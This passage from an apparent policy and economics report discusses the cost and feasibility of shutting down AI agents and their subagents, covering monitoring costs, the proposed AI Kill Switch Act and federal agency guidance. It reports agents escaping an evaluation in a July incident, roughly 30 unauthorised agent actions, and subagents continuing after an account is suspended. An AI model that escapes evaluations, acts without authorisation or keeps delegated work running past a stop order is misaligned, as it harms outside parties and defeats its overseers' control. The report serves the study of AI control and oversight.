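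For the shop, monitoring would be cheaper than approval. If the computing for the payment job cost $300, monitoring at OpenAI's rate would add $60, while a person paid $60 an hour would cost $168 to approve the delegations. Monitoring also lets the agents keep working unless it raises an alarm. But it gets more expensive when a company divides the work. If a group uses 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent, monitoring the group costs about three quarters as much as running the single agent unmonitored. (This combines figures from two companies and two different years, so it is only a rough guide.)

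Competition could still push companies to monitor less. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI won't pass the expense on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its computing it monitors. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough to continue without slowing down.

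### Incidents, liability and customers

Losing control of agents also costs companies money and time. After the July incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it planned to release. It also wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". These expenses and delays give companies a good commercial reason to keep their agents stoppable.

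Much of the damage falls on outsiders, however. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 unauthorised agent actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party. Developers have less reason to prevent harm to outsiders unless a law or contract makes them pay for it. Participants in a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, called for stronger contract terms on vendors' responsibilities and incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. That suggests many existing contracts are weak on both, so liability may matter more in future.

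Customers should want an off-switch, but there is little evidence of how much they will pay for one. The security specialists in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* recommend giving each agent its own identity, narrow permissions and credentials that expire. Expiring credentials help with the subagent problem because they eventually cut off a subagent that everyone has forgotten. The article also raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to shut down an agent that is part of a larger product. The customer would need that answer in its contract, because a vendor may be slow to stop a job that is harming only one customer.

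### Bills and official guidance

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps.

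The maximum fine would be $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its systems, so even the lower maximum would exceed its income from them. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, the higher maximum would be about nine hours' revenue.

The bill does not mention subagents. Suspending the shop's account would not stop the ledger comparison or the error-sorting model, because neither depends on the account. The bill would require a company to confirm that it had carried out an emergency order, and the government to verify this, but neither requirement clearly extends to work that agents have left elsewhere. The bill's definition of an incident also excludes structured testing. The July incident began in an evaluation, so lawyers could argue over whether the bill would have covered agents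 that had escaped from an evaluation.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that a mandate could do harm because companies might meet the government's minimum and stop there, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is a real risk for orchestrated systems, because a company could show that it can switch off a model without testing whether the work that model delegated also stops. Requiring system-wide tests would avoid much of this risk, but the bill leaves such details to later rulemaking.

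John Kennedy's Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also require a kill switch but would leave its use to the companies. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September 2026, but Rand Paul objected. Paul worried that the requirement was so broad it would cover search engines and medical software. His objection blocked unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill, and both bills were still proposals when IT Brew described them that autumn.

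Official guidance comes closer to addressing the subagent problem. On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include building ways to quickly block, contain or terminate agents, and limiting how they can persist. The agencies are particularly concerned about agents that copy model weights or run models without monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that operators should have a shutdown policy for when monitors fail, and should check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents.

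Guidance published in May by CISA and its partners in five countries suits a company like the shop, which only uses agents, better than that document, which is written mainly for others. Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agencies advise starting with clearly defined, low-risk tasks and treat human oversight as a prerequisite. A payment system is a poor first task by that standard. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in the NIST workshop also warned that agent failures may outpace human responders, so human oversight can't mean approving every step, and some stops will have to be automatic.

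### Many subagents or unsupervised ones

The commercial pressure towards unsupervised agents is stronger than the pressure towards many subagents, so a company could easily end up with a single agent that nobody supervises. Dividing work among subagents helps with some tasks and wastes money on others, and as single agents improve, many of the tasks that benefit now may no longer need it. Removing human approval saves time whether one agent does the job or 84 do, and that time becomes a larger share of the total as models get faster.

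When a company uses many subagents, the two pressures reinforce each other. Each extra subagent adds a decision for a person to approve, which makes approval harder to justify. Once nobody approves them, the main limits on their number are the software's settings and the computing bill. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question, and the company had to write rules about how much effort to spend on each kind of question. It had a financial reason to do this, since every unnecessary subagent uses tokens.

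Supervision by other agents can also save companies more than it costs. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors caused about four times as much extra work in groups without cross-checking as in groups where an orchestrator checked the results. That gives companies a reason to keep an orchestrator in charge, but the orchestrator will be checking whether the work is correct and may never check whether somebody can stop the work.

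Removing human approval doesn't have to make a job harder to stop. A central cut-off such as OpenAI's Control Room adds little delay to ordinary work, so a firm gains much less by removing it than by removing an approver who takes 168 minutes. Features that make agents reliable are a greater commercial threat to stopping them. Anthropic built its research system to resume after errors because restarting was expensive and frustrated users. It also expected that letting agents run concurrently and create subagents as needed would eventually justify the added complexity, and Claude Code now runs subagents in the background by default. Customers have good reasons to want both features, but developers have to make stop orders an exception to automatic recovery.
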